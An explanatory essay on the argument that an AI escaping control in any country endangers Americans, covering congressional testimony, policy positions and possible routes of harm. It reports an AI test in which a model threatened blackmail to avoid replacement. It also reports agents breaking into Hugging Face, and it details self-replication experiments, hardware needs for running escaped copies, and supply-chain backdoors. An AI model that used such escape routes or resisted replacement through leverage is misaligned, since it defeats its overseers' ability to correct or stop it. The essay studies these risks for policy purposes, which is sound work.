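# The argument that a loss of control over AI in any country endangers the United States

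## What does the argument claim?

Some American lawmakers, former officials and researchers argue that if any AI developer in any country loses control of a capable enough system, Americans are in danger. This is the shared-vulnerability argument. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, put a version of it to three witnesses on 25 June 2025, at the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), which otherwise dealt mostly with how to beat China. Her question had three parts. Should Americans worry that authoritarian states such as China or Russia "may lose control over their own advanced systems"? Could instability of that kind "pose global consequences regardless of whether we get our own houses into order"? And might "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own," produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor that, globally, we will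 need to contend with"? (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work. ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any person.)

Her time ran out, and she asked for written answers. That week, the newsletter Transformer quoted her question in *Washington is waking up to AGI* (2025), but the shortened version covered only whether the danger exists. It left out the middle and most demanding part, where she asked whether the United States could do enough about the danger alone.

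### What it means to lose control of an AI

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that build the most capable models of the day, keep their best weights secret. Others publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. A model on its own only produces output. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, code or other software to carry out long tasks with little human supervision, so it can affect computers other than the one it runs on.

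In this argument, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Payment software that crashes after a bad update also acts against its owner's wishes, but this is an ordinary failure because engineers can withdraw the update and the software does nothing to prevent them.

Loss of control also differs from misuse, in which people do harm by directing an AI system that obeys them. If a foreign army uses an AI agent to attack an American power company, the damage may be enormous, but Washington can threaten whoever gave the orders. Threats achieve much less against a government that cannot stop a system its own laboratory has lost control of.

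If a Chinese group steals the weights of an American model and runs them, the American laboratory has lost its secret. But the model does what the thieves tell it, so this is misuse rather than loss of control. The usual scholarly definition of loss of control also excludes this case. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reserve the term for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

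The distinction between misuse and loss of control blurs when somebody sets a system loose on purpose. Bengio and colleagues consider people who might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the deliberate release of highly agentic systems among the ways loss of control could happen. It seems most sensible to treat such a case as misuse that becomes loss of control once the person responsible can no longer call the system back.

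Published definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe an event must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single agent that ignored instructions for an afternoon could meet that definition. The wording in Bengio and colleagues is much narrower, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because it separates catastrophes from events that are merely worrying. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, uses a loose definition that includes even a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails.

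Stix and colleagues (2025) found no definition of loss of control that policymakers could act on, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* sorts events by degree instead. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, up to human extinction.

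What counts as evidence depends on the definition of loss of control. Under the loosest definition, loss of control is already routine and tells Americans very little about their safety. Under the strictest, it has never happened, and only a disaster could show that it can. The shared-vulnerability argument is about bounded and strict cases, and lesser incidents serve as hints about whether the larger ones are possible.

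The argument also concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which an AI system evades or resists its overseers. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Passive loss of control might also do a country serious harm, but there is no obvious reason why that harm would spread to another country.

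*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that people write at length about losing control without establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control always belongs to someone in particular, at some particular level. That second point is easy to miss in an argument about nations. A laboratory in Shenzhen could completely lose control of a system without any harm to Americans, if American network defenders still kept the system out of everything Americans care about.

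### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some developer, somewhere, may lose control of a capable AI system.
2. Such a system could act far from the laboratory that made it.
3. It would have no reason to spare Americans.
4. So every developer's failures put Americans at risk.

The first premise requires only one developer to lose control of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues break this into three conditions: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the chance. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed widely about the future. They made this assessment before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging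 Face that summer.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the experimental evidence from 19 studies. The studies bear on eight properties an uncontrollable system might need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the paper's authors separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. The paper's overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The experiments mostly point towards the danger, but they have serious flaws. No study got a high rating for carrying over to real use, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of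 the most dangerous abilities could. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a realistic test of whether a model can escape would give it the chance to escape. Their evidence also covers models only up to mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

The developer need not be American or Chinese. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars could push governments or armed groups to deploy AI systems hastily and give them too much power, in places where outsiders would struggle to notice trouble or step in. This depends on capable systems reaching those governments or groups, for example as open-weight models. Kempkey and colleagues call the hypothesis the most speculative in their paper and decline to quantify it.

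The evidence for the second premise is thinner. A runaway system would be really hard to stop if it could self-replicate, meaning copy itself to new computers and run there without human help. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of self-replication that met their criteria. The studies had conflicting results, and Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence "speculative". Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably complete steps such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, though in one laboratory experiment a model copied files that researchers had presented to it as its own weights to new servers.

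The premise can hold even without self-replication. An agent that never leaves its home data centre can still reach an American company over the internet, as a human hacker does. Unlike an agent that has copied itself abroad, it can be switched off by someone in its home country, provided they notice what it is doing and want to stop it.

The third premise is that a superintelligent system could harm people without hating them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress that it might do so as a by-product of pursuing something else, for instance by consuming resources people need. They borrow Stephen Hawking's image of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The reason to expect conflict is that more resources, more power and continued operation help with almost any goal,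 so a system pursuing nearly anything would have grounds to prevent people from shutting it down.

Some philosophers reject this and expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to arrive at sound moral views. Rendall and colleagues answer that the idea is contested, and that a system might recognize what morality requires and still not do it. They don't claim certainty, and they quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either way about whether AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes poses an existential risk.

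The word "Americans" is also debatable. The argument treats every country as equally exposed because an indifferent system has no nationality. But Rendall and colleagues also expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and a system might keep some of that training after it escaped its makers' control. It would then be partial rather than indifferent, and the danger to Americans would depend a good deal on who had trained it.

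If all three premises hold, Americans face some risk from every developer whose systems are capable enough, but the argument doesn't establish how large that risk is. Each premise claims only that something "may" or "could" happen, and the chance that all three things happen is smaller than the chance of the least likely one. People who cite the argument often want a much stronger conclusion, and they might mean any of three things.

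### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim, the reach claim, is that a system that escapes control abroad could harm Americans. For example, an agent might escape from a Chinese laboratory, run on rented servers in several countries, and knock out a hospital network in Ohio while gathering computing power for itself. The reach claim requires only that something like this is possible, so one well-documented case would establish it, provided the system was acting against its developer's wishes and the developer could not stop it. Until there is such a case, the claim depends on evidence for each step separately.

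The equal-danger claim is that a loss of control over AI would harm Americans about equally whatever country it began in. If the claim is right, Americans should expect about the same harm from an agent that escapes in Hangzhou as from the same agent escaping in San Francisco. No single incident can show this. Testing the claim would require comparing escapes of similar systems from different countries, or at least comparing the factors that determine the damage: how early Americans learn of the escape, whether American authorities can reach the computers involved, and what the makers trained the system to do.

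The claim that a loss of control would be equally dangerous in any country is about the harm that would follow, not about which country is more likely to lose control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, described to the same 2025 hearing how models had misbehaved in tests, then said, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". Even if he is right, an AI that escaped from either country could do Americans the same damage.

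The dependence claim, the subject of Tokuda's middle question, is that safety measures in the United States cannot reduce American risk below the level set by developers in other countries. For example, if Congress passed a strict safety law and every American laboratory fully obeyed it, Americans would still be at risk if a foreign laboratory lost control of a system as dangerous as the ones the law was meant to prevent.

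Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten laboratories, five of them American, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a system that goes on to harm Americans. The chance of at least one such event in a year is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6 percent. If the five American laboratories became perfectly safe, the chance would fall to $1 - 0.99^{5}$, or about 4.9 percent, and no further safety work at those laboratories could lower it.

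Even where the dependence claim is true, domestic safety removes almost half the risk in this example, but it cannot remove the rest. That remainder is fixed only if no other domestic measure can reduce it. If better-defended American networks stopped half of the foreign escapes from doing any harm, the 4.9 percent would drop to about 2.5 percent. To establish the dependence claim in full, one must therefore show both that foreign developers pose a substantial risk and that American defences can do little about it.

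Of the three claims, the dependence claim has the strongest implications for policy, but it can be true even if the equal-danger claim is false. Even if an AI that escaped abroad did only half as much harm as one that escaped in the United States, no American safety law could reduce that risk.

### Five questions for the comparisons

Since nobody has seen a strict loss of control, people reason about it by comparison. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do today. Pandemics and nuclear accidents are the other obvious comparisons. These comparisons can mislead, because two things may be alike in one respect but quite different in the respect that matters. Five questions help to judge whether a comparison is sound.

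Three questions bear on the claim that a loss of control is equally dangerous to the United States wherever it happens. The first is how the threat spreads, and in particular whether it needs a carrier, such as a person on an aeroplane, the wind, or a machine with a certain software flaw. The second is whether distance weakens it. If harm decreases with every mile, a country an ocean away has less to fear than a neighbour, and that alone would refute the equal-danger claim. The third is whether the threat adapts when people act against it. A defence that works against something fixed may stop working against something that changes, and an AI system able to plan might change deliberately.

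The fourth question is who can stop it. If only the country of origin can, Americans depend on that country's competence and goodwill, much as the dependence claim supposes. They depend on it far less if anyone can. The fifth question is whether the country of origin has a reason to hide what happened. A government that fears embarrassment, or fears revealing how advanced its systems are, may stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

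## Who makes the argument in the United States, and for what purpose?

None of the three witnesses answered Tokuda's question aloud. Jack Clark later replied in writing to Representatives Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens in *Questions for the Record* (2025), but not to her. What he and another witness, Mark Beall, said that morning still suggested how they would have answered. Both thought Americans should worry about AI that a Chinese laboratory couldn't control, but only Beall treated this as a reason to talk to Beijing.

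### The hearing of June 2025

Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and now handles government affairs at the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States is in two races with China, an ordinary contest for commercial, military and political advantage and a race towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people may lose control of what they build. In his written statement, Beall (2025) warned of an existential crisis if "any nation" developed superintelligence in today's conditions, "and particularly a hostile nation".

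Beall's phrase "any nation" commits him to the reach claim, but his use of "particularly" means he doesn't make the equal-danger claim. The dangers he listed were ruined electrical grids, incurable viruses and emptied bank accounts, and he expected them from systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". That phrase doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. A hostile government that controls its AI is obviously worse for Americans than a friendly one, because it might aim the system at them. It is much less obvious why a system that nobody controls would be worse if it came from a hostile country, and Beall didn't explain this.

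Beall wrote that nations cannot win the race to superintelligence, only survive it, and that the United States might need a treaty. When he spoke, he left out both points and offered the members steps "to assure American victory". He kept a milder proposal for narrow talks with China about superintelligence, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. He also asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Otherwise, he wanted America to accelerate and to slow China down. He used the argument to support testing at home and talks on a single subject, as part of a policy of keeping the American lead.

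Clark's position was closer to what the committee wanted to hear. He told the members, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), that winning the race to build powerful AI was "necessary but not sufficient", since developers also had to get safety right. He separated misuse from "accident risks", in which AI systems do things their creators never intended. His example was an experiment in which Anthropic made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

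Clark then contrasted managing the problem at home with being unable to manage it in China. The blackmail experiment doesn't support that contrast, because he also said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests. His figures on Chinese models mostly concern misuse. When Anthropic asked 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 4, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. A model that answers such questions is too obedient to its user, but that is little evidence of whether its makers could stop it if it disobeyed them.

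Clark's two better points were that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American laboratories, had not published any policy committing it to test its models for dangerous behaviour, and that Americans would be less likely to hear about such behaviour in Chinese models. He told Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, that they would hear about it in American models because the companies publish their research, but would not hear about it in Chinese ones. If he was right, Americans would have less warning of a model escaping from a Chinese laboratory, which counts against the claim that a loss of control is equally dangerous to them in any country.

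Clark concluded from this that the United States should tighten its export controls on advanced chips, expand federal testing of AI models and adopt AI faster across the government. The export controls fit the dependence claim well, because even if no American safety rule can make a Chinese laboratory careful, Washington can still try to limit what that laboratory is able to build. In his written answers that September, Clark added that the controls preserve America's bargaining position for setting international norms, and that the office enforcing them would also be needed to verify future agreements. He therefore saw a larger lead as a help to diplomacy, though he didn't ask for talks about loss of control.

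The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, made the most even-handed statement of the morning. After playing a film clip of what he called "a rogue AI army", he said that nobody should release advanced AI before knowing it is safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI". This comes close to the equal-danger claim, and he used it to promote domestic rules. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. But an American statute can't bind a company in Hangzhou, so the bill addressed only the danger from American AI. He had a separate bill for Chinese AI, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. That might protect government data, but it would do nothing about a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

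Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, saw this gap. According to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP, he said that "just having domestic norms is not enough" and called for something like a Geneva Convention to limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes". This is nearly the same as the dependence claim, but Moulton was mainly thinking of autonomous weapons and civilian casualties, where a government acts intentionally.

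### Former officials and policy institutes

Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, made the argument in January 2026 as part of a long list of AI risks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) began with terrorists who might use AI, then turned to military systems that could start a war by accident and trading systems that could crash a market. He imagined a powerful system pursuing aims its creators never intended and threatening humanity only when "looking further ahead". He didn't say which country would build it, so he made only the reach claim.

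Sullivan wanted senior officials to talk regularly while each country went on competing for the lead. In office he had worked to preserve the American lead, and he didn't apologize for it. He thought intense competition made diplomacy necessary. He also saw that loss of control would fit awkwardly into the arms-control tradition he was drawing on. Arms-control talks mostly dealt with states threatening other states, whereas no state intends the danger of a system acting against its makers' wishes. Inspectors would also find it much harder to discover everything an algorithm can do than to count missiles.

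In April 2026, three Americans took the argument to Shanghai and Beijing. Beall went with Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent and former White House cybersecurity official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Beall made a philosophical case for restraint that drew on Western and Confucian thought. Elmgren explained ways to monitor AI systems too complex for people to supervise unaided. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs that developers are losing control.

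Just before President Trump met President Xi in May 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that AI presents risks "neither country can manage alone" and that making common cause on them "is not a concession". This applies the dependence claim to both countries, since each country's safety depends on the other's laboratories. They used the claim to support official talks. They reported that their private conversations showed a basis for such talks, but they had gone to promote the idea, and nobody else has described those conversations.

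Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was more cautious. In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* of catastrophes that "could spill across borders", which is the reach claim. But he expected the most important decisions to happen inside each country, and he wanted each to reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other did. So he didn't hold an extreme version of the dependence claim, in which safety at home is futile without safety abroad. He wanted the two governments to exchange safety knowledge, and he warned against letting China trade promises about safety for looser chip controls.

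The broadest claim from a policy institute appeared in September 2026, shortly before a planned round of talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments. In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz argued that loss of control could endanger "Americans, Chinese, and people around the world". This is close to the equal-danger claim, but they did not compare how much danger each group faced. Their list of harms also included individuals using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

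Conner and colleagues wanted American officials to ask China directly whether it would consider slowing the most advanced AI development. They thought Beijing might listen out of self-interest, since the Communist Party probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than its own. They also recommended that the United States consider publishing its research on keeping AI under control, even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might use it to build safer models. That recommendation makes little sense unless one believes that AI accidents in China can hurt the United States. They limited the offer to safety research and supported protecting other American technology from theft.

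### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* (2026) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on the first day and the support of two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324. Among them were Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

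The signatories feared that AI development could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, especially once AI systems do much of the research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that development, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country could slow development alone.

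This argument applies the dependence claim to speed. A laboratory that slows down alone gives up its position, while the danger from the others remains. The reasoning applies to two companies in San Francisco as much as to the United States and China, and it doesn't require either country's developers to be more careless than the other's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to.

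The letter was vague about what pacing would involve, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the signatories chose their words with Washington in mind. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models under few public rules. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own. The letter also requested tools without any commitment to use them, so people with very different views of a slowdown could sign it.

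The position was also convenient for the companies. Conner and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their models hacked outside organizations that summer, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Neither adopted a formal pause, and if slowing down alone achieves nothing, they had no reason to. But a company that simply wanted to keep going would also endorse the argument, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the argument is true.

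Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a somewhat different reason for pacing. Axios quoted him as saying that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He meant better defences, which would weaken the dependence claim to the extent that they worked.

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asked for both a slowdown and a lasting lead over autocracies. Earlier that summer, he had warned about authoritarian states building stronger AI than the United States. A slowdown gives all developers more time to learn how to control their systems, while a lead guards against what an autocratic government might do with a powerful system that obeys it.

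A lead can also allow a limited slowdown. Clark told Congress that, by Anthropic's estimate, DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. American laboratories could spend a year on safety and still be ahead if their lead were 18 months, but not if it were 6. But that year would not reduce the danger from Chinese systems unless China slowed down too, and China has little reason to accept an agreement meant partly to keep it behind.

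### Safety arguments in a Washington worried about China

The full title of the 2025 hearing was *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War. In that setting, the shared-vulnerability argument has an advantage over most other arguments for AI safety, because a member can accept it without trusting China, blaming American companies or giving up on winning. Beall's framing of two races has the same advantage, since he asked the committee to treat superintelligence as an exception and keep competing everywhere else.

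Safety advocates were pleased with the result. Transformer reported that lawmakers had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago". The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Interest also crossed party lines. At another gathering of lawmakers, according to an account on Rep. Min's website, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel that included Beall whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

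A speaker who makes the argument without mentioning China may be received less favorably. Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled potential conflicts of interest, given that some of its team had held influential roles at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. He replied that the company had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology people can rely on.

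The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), said he understood Clark's difficult position but found his answer deeply disappointing. He thought Clark was holding back about how serious the danger was. He also complained that most of the hearing was based on the assumption that what matters is whether democracies beat authoritarian states. In his view, if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, everyone loses by default, even if America builds it first.

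If Mowshowitz is right, talk of Chinese accidents could do harm. Members of Congress who hear that a Chinese laboratory may lose control of its AI could easily conclude that American laboratories should hurry. Chinese laboratories would then have reason to hurry too, and both would have less time for the safety work that prevents accidents. Ignorance makes this worse because, as Sheehan points out, leaders who know nothing of the other side's precautions will assume there are none. The third witness in 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, did almost exactly this when he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. He also worried that America would move too slowly if it dwelt on them.

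Some evidence suggests that the argument can help justify racing China on AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He started from much the same premise as the employees' letter but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This doesn't show that safety advocates persuaded him, since American officials wanted to outrun China long before anyone in Congress discussed loss of control.

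Clark said in 2025 that safety and speed didn't conflict. He compared AI to cars, which sell better with airbags and seat belts, and said that Anthropic had seen no trade-off so far. That was easier to believe before OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop training models to strengthen their safeguards. Once safety work slows development, it matters a great deal which policy a speaker uses the argument to support. An offer to publish safety research would be hard to turn into a reason for racing, but chip controls would be easier to use that way because Beijing already regards them as an attempt to hold China back.

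## How could a system that escapes abroad harm Americans?

The people who make the argument in Washington say little about how a system in a foreign laboratory would harm Americans. Beall's list of disasters, for example, left out the steps in between. The size of the danger depends on those steps, because each one gives somebody a chance to stop the system. Harm could reach Americans by at least six routes. Some require the system to copy itself around the world, while others are possible even if it stays where its makers put it.

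### Breaking into American networks from foreign servers

In the simplest case, an agent could hack into American companies from the data centre where it already runs, in Shenzhen for example. It would need an open internet connection, enough hacking skill, and enough time before somebody switched it off.

AI systems have quickly become better hackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, grades its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9 percent of the time. By the end of 2025 the best models succeeded at them half the time, and one had become the first to complete any expert-level task. Models still did badly in long simulated attacks that required completing several stages in sequence. That finding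 is already old for a field that changes this quickly, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer.

If nobody in China turned off the computers, network operators could block traffic from Shenzhen, but a competent hacker would get around this by sending traffic through computers in other countries. American defenders can do the most without anyone's permission, by fixing known flaws, watching for intruders and keeping dangerous equipment off the internet. A water company whose pumps have no outside connection is fairly safe from attacks over the internet.

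### Copies on rented or stolen computers

Turning off the data centre stops the system only if it runs nowhere else. If it can copy itself, people may have to find and disable every copy. To make a copy, the system must get its own weights, rent or break into a suitable computer, install itself there and keep running without the owner noticing.

AISI measures these skills with 20 simplified tasks, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were best at getting money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the whole sequence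 undetected. It also had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

A system that scores 60 percent on separate tasks would succeed much less often if it had to complete several in a row. If copying took four steps and a model completed each one 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$). But a system that can keep trying does not need a high success rate.

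Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on whether models can copy themselves conflicted, partly because researchers measured different things. One of the two studies used AISI's separate tasks and suggested that models fell short. The other ran a few complete copying scenarios and got positive results. Neither study showed a model continuing to replicate despite realistic obstacles, such as having to find computing power and avoid detection.

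Newer experiments combine more of the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy working. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

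These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and its success rate falls from 33 to 15 percent if those runs count as failures. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude could set up a different model.

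A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) copied itself in 19 percent of runs, and a much smaller one did so in 33 percent. In a separate demonstration, the smaller model copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

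Air and colleagues made the task fairly easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew the target's name and was told to replicate. The researchers thought the hardest part outside the experiment would probably be finding computers with the right chips that the agent could reach and break into. So the experiment shows that current models can carry out the sequence when somebody sets it up for them, but not that they could survive on the open internet or would try to.

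The speed is still worrying because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. The harm would depend on what the copies did next. In an earlier explanation of its tests, AISI described a range from something like a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

Some copies might run inside the United States, where Washington could deal with them most easily. A court can order an American cloud company to close an account, and the police can seize a server. If a copy is running in a country with a hostile government or hardly any government, American officials can only ask for help or break into the computer themselves.

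### Where a trillion-parameter model could run

A large model needs a lot of hardware, which limits where it could copy itself. To run at a useful speed, it must keep its weights in the memory of accelerators, specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI. The larger Qwen model's 122 billion parameters took up about 119 gigabytes, or about one byte each. Air and colleagues ran it on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights filled about 74 percent of that memory, leaving room for the text the model was working on.

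Some of the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. At the same rate, the weights of such a model would take up about 975 gigabytes. The number of chips it needs is

$$N = \frac{P \times b}{f \times M}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bytes that each one takes up, $M$ is the memory of one chip and $f$ is the share of that memory the weights can fill. Using the Qwen figures,

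$$N = \frac{10^{12} \times 0.975}{0.74 \times 80 \times 10^{9}} \approx 16.5$$

so the model would need 17 chips. Engineers can squeeze each parameter into half a byte, usually at some cost in quality, and then 9 chips would be enough. At two bytes per parameter the model would need 34. Chips with twice the memory would halve all these numbers.

The cost of renting the chips would not stop an escaped system for long. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 17 of them would cost about $1,000 to $1,600 a day. A system that had stolen a modest amount of money could pay that.

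The harder problem for the system would be finding somewhere to run. An ordinary office server has far fewer than 17 of these chips. The chips also need very fast connections to one another, so the system couldn't take over one chip in each of 17 buildings. Copies of a trillion-parameter model would mostly have to run in specialised data centres, whose owners keep track of who is using the chips. Officials would have a fairly short list of places to search if they knew where those data centres were and the owners cooperated. The United States has more of these data centres than any other country, so many of the computers that could run a model escaped from China are under American law.

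The limit is much weaker for small models. The Qwen model that reached India has 27 billion parameters and needed only one chip, and Air and colleagues think models of this size are within reach of consumer hardware. A large system that couldn't find enough hardware to run on could perhaps install smaller models to work for it, as Claude did in the experiment. The smaller models would be less capable, but AISI estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

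### Tampering with software that everyone uses

An agent could attack many American companies at once if it managed to tamper with code they all use. Most commercial software contains free components that volunteers maintain online, and programmers anywhere in the world can suggest changes to them. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool present on many Linux computers. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had put it there after more than two years of useful contributions. Nobody has publicly established who that was or what country they worked in.

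An AI system could try the same thing with the hardware it already had. It would need to write good code, which current models can do, and keep a volunteer's trust for as long as the deception took. It is much less clear that a system could keep that trust for two years, but it might not have to, since it could approach hundreds of projects at once.

If an escaped AI hid a back door in software that American firms use, reviewers could catch it before release. Companies could also wait a few weeks before installing new versions, so that others have time to find problems. If both precautions failed, American firms would install the code themselves and let the attacker past the defences that protect them from foreign servers. The back door would remain a danger even after the AI's makers regained control, because switching off the AI wouldn't remove it.

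### Helping people who want biological weapons

An escaped system might also help someone make a biological weapon. That would be misuse, but the loss of control would make it harder to prevent, because the developer could no longer monitor the conversation or close the account.

AISI compared people without scientific training who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. The people using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus in a laboratory, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI also found that models answered questions about failed experiments much better than human experts did. Someone with a written protocol must still obtain the materials, find a laboratory and carry out the procedures, although AISI reported that AI helped novices with difficult practical work too.

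Companies that sell genetic material can screen their orders, and the police can look for people trying to get around the screening. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on an exercise about AI-assisted viruses at the American research organisation RAND to propose, among other measures, better disease surveillance, early-warning systems and more intelligence work. All of these would help whether the AI came from the United States or abroad.

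The danger an escaped system would add depends on what people can already download. Anybody can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and if open models are only a few months behind the escaped system, a would-be terrorist might soon be able to get similar help from one of them. The escaped system would add more danger if it were far ahead of open models, or if it sought a biological weapon for its own purposes and paid or tricked people into doing the laboratory work.

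### Damage abroad that spreads through trade and finance

A system could hurt Americans without affecting any American computers. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, car factories in the United States cut production because they couldn't get Japanese parts. An AI that disabled ports or chip factories in East Asia could cause similar shortages. Financial losses could spread faster, because banks and investors own claims on one another across borders and may start selling before anyone knows how large the losses are.

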